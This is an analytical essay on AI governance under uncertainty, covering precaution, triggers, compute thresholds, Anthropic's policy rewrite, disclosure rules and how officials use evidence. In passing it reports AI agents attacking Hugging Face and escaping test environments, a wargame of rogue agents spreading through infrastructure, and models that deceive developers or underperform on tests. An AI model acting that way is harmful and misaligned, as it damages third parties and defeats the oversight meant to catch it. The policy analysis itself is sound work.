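Many environmental laws and treaties include the precautionary principle, that governments should take precautions before the science is settled, but versions of it differ enormously. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone who maximises expected value would object to this version, but it seems to conflict with Casado's marginal-risk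 test.

Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, people who want to do something risky must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on them. For AI, that would mean something like strict licensing, with permission denied by default.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing. If regulators block a new drug because it might harm patients, other patients may die without it. A rule against creating risks would forbid both approving and blocking the drug. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. It would also rule out strict licensing in the table, because licensing loses 10 in the benign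 world and nobody has shown that it is safe.

He still supports precaution for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, where the worst-case rule is most plausible. He would have regulators choose the option whose worst case is least bad, while considering what the precaution costs and what risks it creates.

*A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, gives stricter conditions, most of which come from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face unacceptable results under the other options. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. AI may meet the first condition, but it fits the second poorly, because a patient whose disease a better model might help to cure cares a great deal about gains above the minimum.

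*AI Snake Oil* argues against the precautionary principle, as Casper and colleagues note. Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent essay opposes extraordinary intervention. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises one of its objections as that such measures restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. This objection is strong for systems that can be withdrawn after the first harm, but much weaker for open weights.

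Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2018 that policymakers can't wait for science to catch up when facts are uncertain, values conflict and the stakes are high. It noted that forecasts of jobs lost to automation ranged from 1.8 million to two billion. A range that wide is a good reason not to rely on any one forecast, but policymakers writing a precautionary rule would still have to decide which jobs to protect and how much growth to give up for them.

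### Searching for the conditions under which a policy fails

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described another approach, which RAND calls robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions that together make it fail, revise it and test it again. Officials then consider whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about. They may still disagree about that, but it is a much narrower question than how the future will turn out.

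RAND researchers tried this with a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain reached the groundwater, all at the same time. The agency could then watch for these conditions and prepare extra conservation measures without agreeing on a climate forecast first.

The standby powers in the table show how the method might work for AI. Their payoff of −20 in the dangerous world assumes that officials notice the danger in time. If we add a world where they don't, standby powers would have a payoff of −101 there, the full loss plus the cost of setting them up. Their largest regret would rise from 15 to 96, and strict licensing, whose largest regret is 20, would become the least-regret choice.

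An analyst who found this failure would try to repair the policy before abandoning it. Suppose regular inspections lower the payoff by 2 and ensure that officials always notice the danger. The revised policy yields 7 in the benign world and −22 in both dangerous ones, so its largest regret is 17, and it beats licensing again. The discussion can then focus on whether inspections would catch the danger, which a government can at least test.

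*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* applies part of this idea to AI. It draws on three possible futures described by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress is slower, steady or faster. The OECD doesn't give them probabilities. The paper recommends that public institutions design controls that would remain usable in all three. But it reports no test of its framework, so it leaves out the search for failures that makes RAND's method useful.

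Such a search would also be harder for AI than for water, because hydrologists have decent models of rivers, while nobody has a tested model of how AI agents, companies and governments would interact in a crisis. If the model is bad, all 10,000 runs of it can miss the same failure.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also want robust policies, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if the essay's main assumptions turned out to be wrong. Their "no regret" policies include better technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Englander usefully adds in a comment that policies should also help if the risk is high.

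Some decisions have no option that works well whichever experts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend cautiously encouraging open models while staying ready to change course. That is reasonable for most models, but changing course would come too late if a dangerous model were already public.

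### When tiny probabilities take over

Expected value has its own problem when the possible loss is enormous, because its precise answer then depends on a probability nobody knows. Suppose the loss from having no rules in the dangerous world is a million instead of 100, and everything else in the table stays the same. The government should then choose standby powers if the chance of danger is above about one in a million, but no rules if it is one in a billion. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

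Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes belief in God worthwhile. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, any chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. Someone else could use the same reasoning to call strict licensing infinitely bad, by claiming it has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague.

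One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in 100,000. But among a thousand independent risks just below that limit, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one happens, and a government that ignored each risk would ignore that combined chance too. To avoid this, it would have to group related risks before applying the limit, and people could disagree about the groups. Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic seems more promising, because it requires a plausible account of how the harm would happen instead of a probability.

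The comparison with Pascal also has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor extend their worry about expected value to a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that threatens billions of lives, but 1 per cent isn't tiny. People insure their houses against fires with a lower annual probability. If the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is even roughly right, the case for taking AI catastrophe seriously doesn't depend on infinite losses or one-in-a-billion chances. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The problem with that estimate is that there is little evidence to support or refute it, which would be true even if the imagined loss were smaller.

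## Preparing rules and powers before the evidence is in

Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent may still agree on what to do if a particular danger appears. A government can turn that agreement into law early, as a rule that takes effect only under a stated condition. It can also hire the people it would need in an emergency and make companies disclose what they know. Some of these preparations cost almost nothing, as supporters often say, but others cost more.

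### One trigger from start to finish

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or regulator names a dangerous capability as the trigger and specifies the safeguards that any model with that capability must have. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it.

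His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger might be that the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person would have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they can make a weapon, but nobody could run it safely. Researchers can instead give novices similarly difficult laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute. They can also let novices ask a human expert for help, note where the help matters most, and later ask a model the same questions. The cheapest tests are written questions about biology, but answering them is much easier than coaching someone through making a weapon. A model that fails these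 tests is probably not dangerous, but one that passes needs a harder test because it might be.

Since no test is exact, a developer can leave a margin by adding safeguards once a model gets close to the trigger. The commitment then requires safeguards that reliably stop determined users from getting weapons advice from the model, which a "red team" checks by trying to get it. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

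Enforcement was the weakest part in 2024. Companies mostly checked themselves through their own boards and promised outside audits. Karnofsky thought formal standards and audits might start within a year or two, and that regulation could follow once the practices had matured. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

A commitment to add safeguards only if tests find a dangerous capability can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a model costs $2 million and the safeguards cost $100 million. Someone who sees a 1 per cent chance that the model has the capability expects the commitment to cost $3 million. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects it to cost $62 million and thinks the money is well spent. But if the tests wrongly flag one harmless model in ten, the sceptic's expected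 cost rises to about $13 million, so the compromise depends on accurate tests.

The idea also appeals to people who want strong evidence before regulation. Transformer notes that if-then commitments closely resemble the 2024 proposal by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues to match possible conditions with policy responses in advance. Neither helps much with harms that build up through many small incidents, as Karnofsky acknowledges. For example, if pupils slowly lose the habit of thinking for themselves, no single test result will show when to act.

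### Compute, revenue and capability

Most laws use triggers that are easier to measure than whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

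By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the Californian one. The developer can calculate this before training starts, but can test the model's capabilities only once it exists.

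Fixed thresholds become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and about 6 × 10^24 in four, which would put it below both thresholds even though it was just as capable. Meanwhile, the European rule would cover many unremarkable models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

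A threshold based on training cost has the same problem. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released R1, a frontier model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the further training that turned the base model into R1, so the full cost was closer to the threshold, but the threshold would still have become outdated.

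Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count as frontier models, because an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can, but this would make the law less predictable for small companies. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups.

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares firms that can't afford lawyers. But revenue measures a company's ability to comply rather than how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would escape the heavier duties in SB 53, no matter what it had built.

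| Trigger | Main advantage | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know it before training | Efficient models, and models that improve by computing for longer when they answer | Large models that are no longer unusual |
| Company revenue | Easy to audit, and spares small firms | Well-funded developers with few sales | Rich companies with harmless models |
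| Tested capability | Closest to the harm itself | Models that underperform in tests | Models that have memorised similar tasks |

Combining triggers doesn't remove these errors. If a duty applies only to rich companies with large models, it misses dangerous models that are efficient or come from companies with low revenue. If either condition is enough, the duty covers more models that are harmless. It would be better to use compute to decide which developers have to run tests, and the test results to decide which models need safeguards. A badly set compute threshold would then do less damage, because the developer of a harmless model above it would pay only for a test.

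### What became of the voluntary commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. The company says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards.

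On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version no longer implies that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by states, for example, is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic (2026) explains that the triggers were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but far fewer people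 are persuaded by an uncertain result.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

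The old commitment had exceptions from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2024, Karnofsky recommended such escape clauses for early voluntary commitments. Williams and Freund report that he also led the 2026 rewrite.

They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could require very costly safeguards or a pause. The rewritten policy dropped the entry-level-researcher threshold for automated AI research, leaving only the threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. An earlier warning point would have been useful, because Claude led a rapidly growing share of the company's research over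 the next six months.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a report every three to six months on its models' risks, including those of some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and most of the new information still comes from the company's assessment of itself. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

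This is only one company's experience, but it fits what Karnofsky wrote in 2024. A voluntary trigger led Anthropic to build the safeguards it could manage, but the company dropped its implied promise to pause before it had to keep it. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June, Amodei called for government to have the power to block dangerous models.

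*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a more radical criticism. It imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers, argues that AI systems have now met or nearly met them, and concludes that companies should pause. The argument's weakness is that nobody made those commitments, and a trigger invented afterwards can always fit what happened. People in 2020 might also have chosen bad triggers, just as Karnofsky expected some of those from 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Still, the paper fairly warns that people get used to each new capability, which is a reason to write triggers down early and let someone other than the developer judge whether they have been met.

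### Rules that produce evidence

Triggers depend on test results and incident records, most of which companies hold. Several kinds of rule can get these disclosed, and each kind reveals different information.

Transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies publish their safety plans, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with its promises. But outsiders learn little from a plan about what is happening inside the company now. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. They would like companies to publish, for instance, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones and how often people review AI systems' work. They would leave most of this disclosure voluntary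 and legally require only information about managing risk.

Confidential reports to a government can include information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, such as how a company protects its model weights. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring such reports, and the AI companies that commented didn't object to the basic idea, but the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of reporting as one email from each of about five companies every few months. That leaves out the tests the emails would describe, which are much more expensive, although the leading companies already run many of them.

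Governments can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong, including in cases that no victim has noticed. How much they learn, and how soon, depends on the details of the reporting duty. Fist and colleagues say that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Even under a 72-hour limit like the one in the federal FRONTIER Act, counted from when OpenAI discovered its own role, its report would have been due a week after Hugging Face announced the attack. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty works much better if the company also has to monitor its agents.

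Outside evaluators can find out whether a company's claims are true. They can also give every company's models the same test, which makes the results comparable. Auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is any good.

Whistleblower protection helps employees disclose what managers know and have chosen not to report. SB 53's extra protection for people who warn of catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address those risks. A network engineer who saw an agent leave its test environment might not qualify. Other California laws protect employees who report violations, but a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even if no law had been broken.

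These rules work best together. A company might state in its published plan that test agents can't reach the internet. If some of them did, an incident report would disclose it, an outside evaluator could check whether the repair works, and an employee could reveal that managers had ignored earlier warnings.

### Radical optionality

An agency that receives such reports needs people who can understand them. In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate well later.

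The argument for preparing early rests on four assumptions: AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did might arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

A preview of Winter and Bullock's essay included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published list omits it, so pessimists can accept the argument too. But Winter and Bullock still rely on a similar assumption when they argue against precaution, because their preferred rule of thumb is that new technologies have usually helped society in the long term. That rule is based on technologies that society survived, so it is weaker evidence about one that might cause extinction.

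They reject leaving AI to the market because governments will end up regulating a technology this powerful anyway, and are likely to do it badly if they are unprepared. They compare AI with nuclear technology, where they think governments overregulated power stations at great cost, but hardly anyone wants a free market in weapons. The argument is persuasive if AI does become comparable to a weapon. A sceptic who doubts that would reject the assumption that regulation is inevitable and see much less need to prepare.

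They also reject strict precaution, partly because advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one, and partly because they don't trust governments to predict which detailed rules a new technology will need. For example, Congress regulated home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete.

They want governments to spend heavily on expertise instead. AI salaries in the private sector can be many times those in government, so they suggest new hiring powers and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. They also want detailed security standards for AI companies, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts.

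Winter and Bullock would accept almost any financial cost to prepare early. They write that a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect would justify the money a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of working. If success would avert 0.01 per cent of a $100 trillion loss, the programme is worth $500 million on average, a twentieth of its cost. If success would avert 1 per cent, it is worth $50 billion. Some preparations would be excellent value, but the importance of AI doesn't make all of them worthwhile.

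### A plan for slowing automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development through international cooperation. Fist and colleagues responded in an August report. They found some evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

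Under the pacing plan, the government and companies would first decide which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would lead it to shift computing power and staff from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but the aim would be to prevent daily jumps like the one Claude Mythos Preview made in cybersecurity.

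The authors don't want anyone to carry this out yet. In Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. Their 23 recommendations are preparations, which they chose by five criteria:

- They should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
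- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
- They shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- They shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. If a year of CAISI's work prevented 1 per cent of the damage from the $200 billion attack in the earlier example, the funding would break even if such an attack had a 4.2 per cent chance of happening each year. The work would also help with many other decisions, so the recommendation fits the third criterion well.

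Another group of recommendations concerns verification, or ways to check that a company or country is keeping an agreement. These include a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Without such tools, the United States could enforce limits on its own companies but would have trouble confirming that Chinese companies had slowed down too. These tools take time to develop, so there is a good case for starting before anyone has decided to use them.

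Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment may be good policy, but they fit the criteria for "low-regret" measures less well. The Institute for Progress includes them to extend the American lead and gain time to manage the risks. But they cost American companies sales whether or not automated research turns out to be dangerous, and they give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips.

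### What preparation can cost

Officials can misuse powers they hold in reserve. In the invented example that compares standby powers with having no rules, standby powers are better on average once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance in the benign world that officials abuse them, causing a loss of 30, that threshold rises to about 4.8 per cent. The risk of abuse is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any budget.

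Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously. They deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposals and cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how a government can turn such powers against a domestic company. They rely on elected politicians to oversee the agencies and argue that better testing and hiring give officials little new opportunity for abuse.

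That seems right about testing and hiring, but a well-informed government with no suitable power may stretch one that legislators wrote for something else, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. A law granting a narrow power could be safer than improvising. It could state who must certify the danger, let a court review the decision quickly, and end any order after 30 days unless the legislature renews it.

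Companies could also gain too much influence over the people who oversee them. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier AI companies and to sign contracts with those companies for safety work. Officials would learn things they could hardly learn from outside, but they would also depend on the companies' cooperation, and some might hope for a much better-paid job there. Rotating staff and making them wait before joining a company they had overseen would reduce the problem, though the wait would make hiring even harder.

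Companies can also game triggers. A company that runs its own tests can decide how hard to look for a dangerous capability. Under the pacing plan, it could relabel ordinary research as safety work, and the label might be partly true, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. In its policy, Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

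Finally, a government can prepare indefinitely and never act. Officials who fund a testing institute can point to it whenever someone asks for a rule. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might stop being enough if severe risks appear, but they don't say what evidence should lead a government to act. The Institute for Progress is more specific. It wants CAISI to draft thresholds, but crossing one would only lead officials to consider moving resources away from the risky research. A law could set a stronger default by requiring the company to stop that research for 60 days while officials decide whether it may continue.

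## How officials respond to uncertain evidence

Triggers and incident reports help only if officials draw sensible conclusions from them. Researchers have tested how officials interpret evidence in development and local government policy, but there is far less evidence about AI policy.

### How far officials move when they see a study

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 people recruited mostly at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of development banks and aid agencies.

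In the main experiment, respondents considered two hypothetical programmes, cash payments to families and school meals, and gave probabilities for how much each would raise school enrolment. They then saw results from two imaginary studies and gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly chose whether one of the results was two percentage points better or two points worse than the respondent had expected. They also randomly gave the results a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none.

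The share of the distance that someone moves from their old estimate towards a new result is called k:

New estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Under the rules of probability, a person should move their estimate a fraction k of the way towards a study's result, where k = V / (V + S), V is the variance of the person's belief and S is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 5. If the study's standard deviation is 0.5, k is 0.8 and the official should expect 4.6 points. If the study's standard deviation is 2, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 3.4. An official who ignored the margin of error might move to 4 in both cases, which would be too little for the precise study and too much for the imprecise one.

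Respondents moved about 17 percentage points further towards good news than towards bad. But the answers were noisy, and only 55 per cent of them neither moved away from the new result nor overshot it. Among those answers, the difference between good and bad news was smaller and not statistically significant. Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the test.

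If both biases are real, they could persist for a long time. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies of a cash programme, a respondent would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for someone who followed the rules of probability. Overconfidence would be the more serious error, because the respondent's 95 per cent range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

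Policymakers were initially more optimistic about the programmes than researchers and more certain of their views, although they knew less about the programmes. Once they saw the evidence, their biases were not significantly larger than the researchers'. The study included only about 84 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Respondents did react to uncertainty when real money was at stake. In another part of the study, 308 people divided a small fund between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. This time they saw real results, and when those for cash payments had a wide margin of error, they gave cash payments 8.4 percentage points less of the fund and research 5.7 points more. An official with an uncertain test result for an AI model might likewise pay for a better test, if one is available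 and the decision can wait.

People also took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. This modestly supports reporting AI test results as AISI does, for instance by saying that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

It's less clear what the bias towards good news would mean for AI. The experiments were about whether a programme works, so the closest parallel is an official who is too quick to believe that a safety rule is working. The results don't show whether officials would be too quick to believe that a model is safe.

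### What Brazilian mayors did with research

In the first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. They had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could offer some of them in exchange for learning what a real study had found. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

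Officials who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter of them didn't move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but apparently still less than the rules of probability would require. Hjort and colleagues found no sign of the bias towards good news that Vivalt and Coville had reported. Officials moved about 31 per cent of the way towards bad news and 33 per cent towards good. The mayors in Hjort and colleagues' study gave single estimates instead of probabilities, and the two groups held very different jobs, so either difference might explain the conflict. It would be unwise to assume that officials in general give more weight to good news.

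Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in American states and districts preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. An official with those preferences might trust a company's analysis of a million chatbot conversations over a randomised trial with 153 novices, even if only the trial could show what effect the chatbot had.

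The second Brazilian experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors attending a national convention to a 45-minute session. An instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several studies, showed a template and answered questions. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

The researchers asked municipal staff 15 to 24 months later whether they sent such reminders. In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, which implies an average increase of about 4 points across all invited municipalities. A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives the 10-point estimate a margin of error of about 13 points either way, though adjusting for differences between municipalities can narrow this. The finding is encouraging, but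 a replication would be useful.

Hjort and colleagues chose tax reminders because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. A law that lets a government block an AI model is none of these things, so a single briefing would probably do less to get one passed. Ignorance may be only part of the problem. *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (Research to Action, 2019) describes a study in Ethiopia in which officials made significantly smaller errors when they had an incentive to gather evidence before deciding. An agency that never rewards its staff for checking a company's claims may learn little from the reports it already has.

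### Surveys of officials about AI

A survey of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities covered AI's future effects and how to regulate it. It had 524 respondents in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republicans had moved noticeably towards majority support by the second wave.

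The timing suggests that ChatGPT had something to do with the change. Officials could try the system themselves, which gave them new evidence about what AI could do, but they also read much more about AI in the news and probably heard more about it from voters. Unless the same people answered both times, some of the change might also reflect differences in who replied. The survey can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of officials who weren't exposed to ChatGPT's release.

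Local officials don't decide whether a company may release a frontier model. They are more likely to decide whether a school district buys a chatbot or a developer builds a data centre. Someone can also support regulation in a survey without being willing to spend political capital on it. The survey's second wave was three years before the break-in at Hugging Face. A similar survey of national legislators before and after that incident would have been more useful for judging how officials respond to evidence of danger.

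### Playing through an AI crisis

RAND's "Day After" exercises put people in a fictional crisis and ask them to advise the US president. Each lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different players, so about 40 to 64 people took part. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee. RAND selected them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, but they didn't have to hold these jobs themselves.

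The players first had to advise the president on how to respond to a massive cyberattack whose source was unknown. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, and they had to advise the president again.

Players who suspected China wanted very different measures from those who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and some of these measures were incompatible. Many thought no good response was possible with current capabilities. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems and trace attacks, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

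Another scenario, Two Moonshots, shows how much players' existing views affected their advice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs in which players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how long the government had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. People who accepted the same facts could still want opposite policies, so new information about the Chinese programme didn't settle the policy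 question.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a similar exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025, spending a full day on AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because these are becoming more plausible. That may be right, but a day of discussing scenarios can't show how plausible they are.

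### What a game can and can't show

The players in these exercises were not a random sample of officials, and people who agree to spend two hours on an AI crisis may already take the subject more seriously than their colleagues. Players also talk to each other, so one persuasive person can change the whole group's view. The four runs of Robot Insurgency are therefore closer to four observations than to 50. If 70 per cent of such groups would reach a particular conclusion, the chance of all four reaching it would be about 24 per cent.

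Some conclusions also reflect how the scenario was written. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, because in the scenario the agents had already spread so widely. Their pessimism is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is or how well a government would handle a smaller one.

Facilitators who ran 43 sessions over four years of a game in which players act as the United States, China and AI companies reported that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. This is more experience than four or six runs can provide, but here too the rules of the game partly determine how dangerous racing is and what cooperation achieves.

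Games are much better at revealing what officials would be missing in a crisis. Smith and colleagues published their report in October 2025. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The damage was far smaller than in the game, but tracing the attack was a real problem. The biological scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) led to proposals for better disease surveillance and early warning. A government can judge whether it needs these things without knowing whether the players were typical.

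RAND could also use its simulations to study how people decide. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, it says it has run hundreds of them for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. If it randomly told half the groups that early evidence pointed to China and the other half that it pointed to a rogue AI, it could measure how much the evidence changed their advice. It could also give both halves the same evidence with different stated levels of confidence, and see whether this changed their advice.

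### Evidence, political reward and trust

An official who changes position after a briefing may have found the evidence convincing. The official may also have seen a political advantage in acting, or trusted the briefer without thinking much about the evidence.

The Brazilian experiment offers a little evidence on whether mayors adopt policies for political reward. Mayors who couldn't run for re-election seemed about as likely to adopt the reminder letters as other mayors, which suggests that mayors weren't just trying to please voters. But only about 16 per cent of the mayors were in their final term, so probably no more than about 60 final-term mayors attended a session. And even a mayor who is about to leave office can benefit from higher tax revenue.

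The experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of trust in those presenting it. A municipal association familiar to the mayors ran the sessions with researchers from well-known universities, and every mayor who attended heard the findings with those names attached. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a simple recommendation from the same organisers, without any research behind it, might have had a similar effect.

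These influences are even harder to separate in AI policy. In the United States, voters in both parties are concerned about AI, and Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince the public that it has the right approach. A senator who supports a safety bill after a demonstration may therefore be responding to the demonstration, to voters or to both. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that would gain or lose from regulation, so some officials might dismiss a warning from Anthropic as marketing but accept the same warning from AISI.

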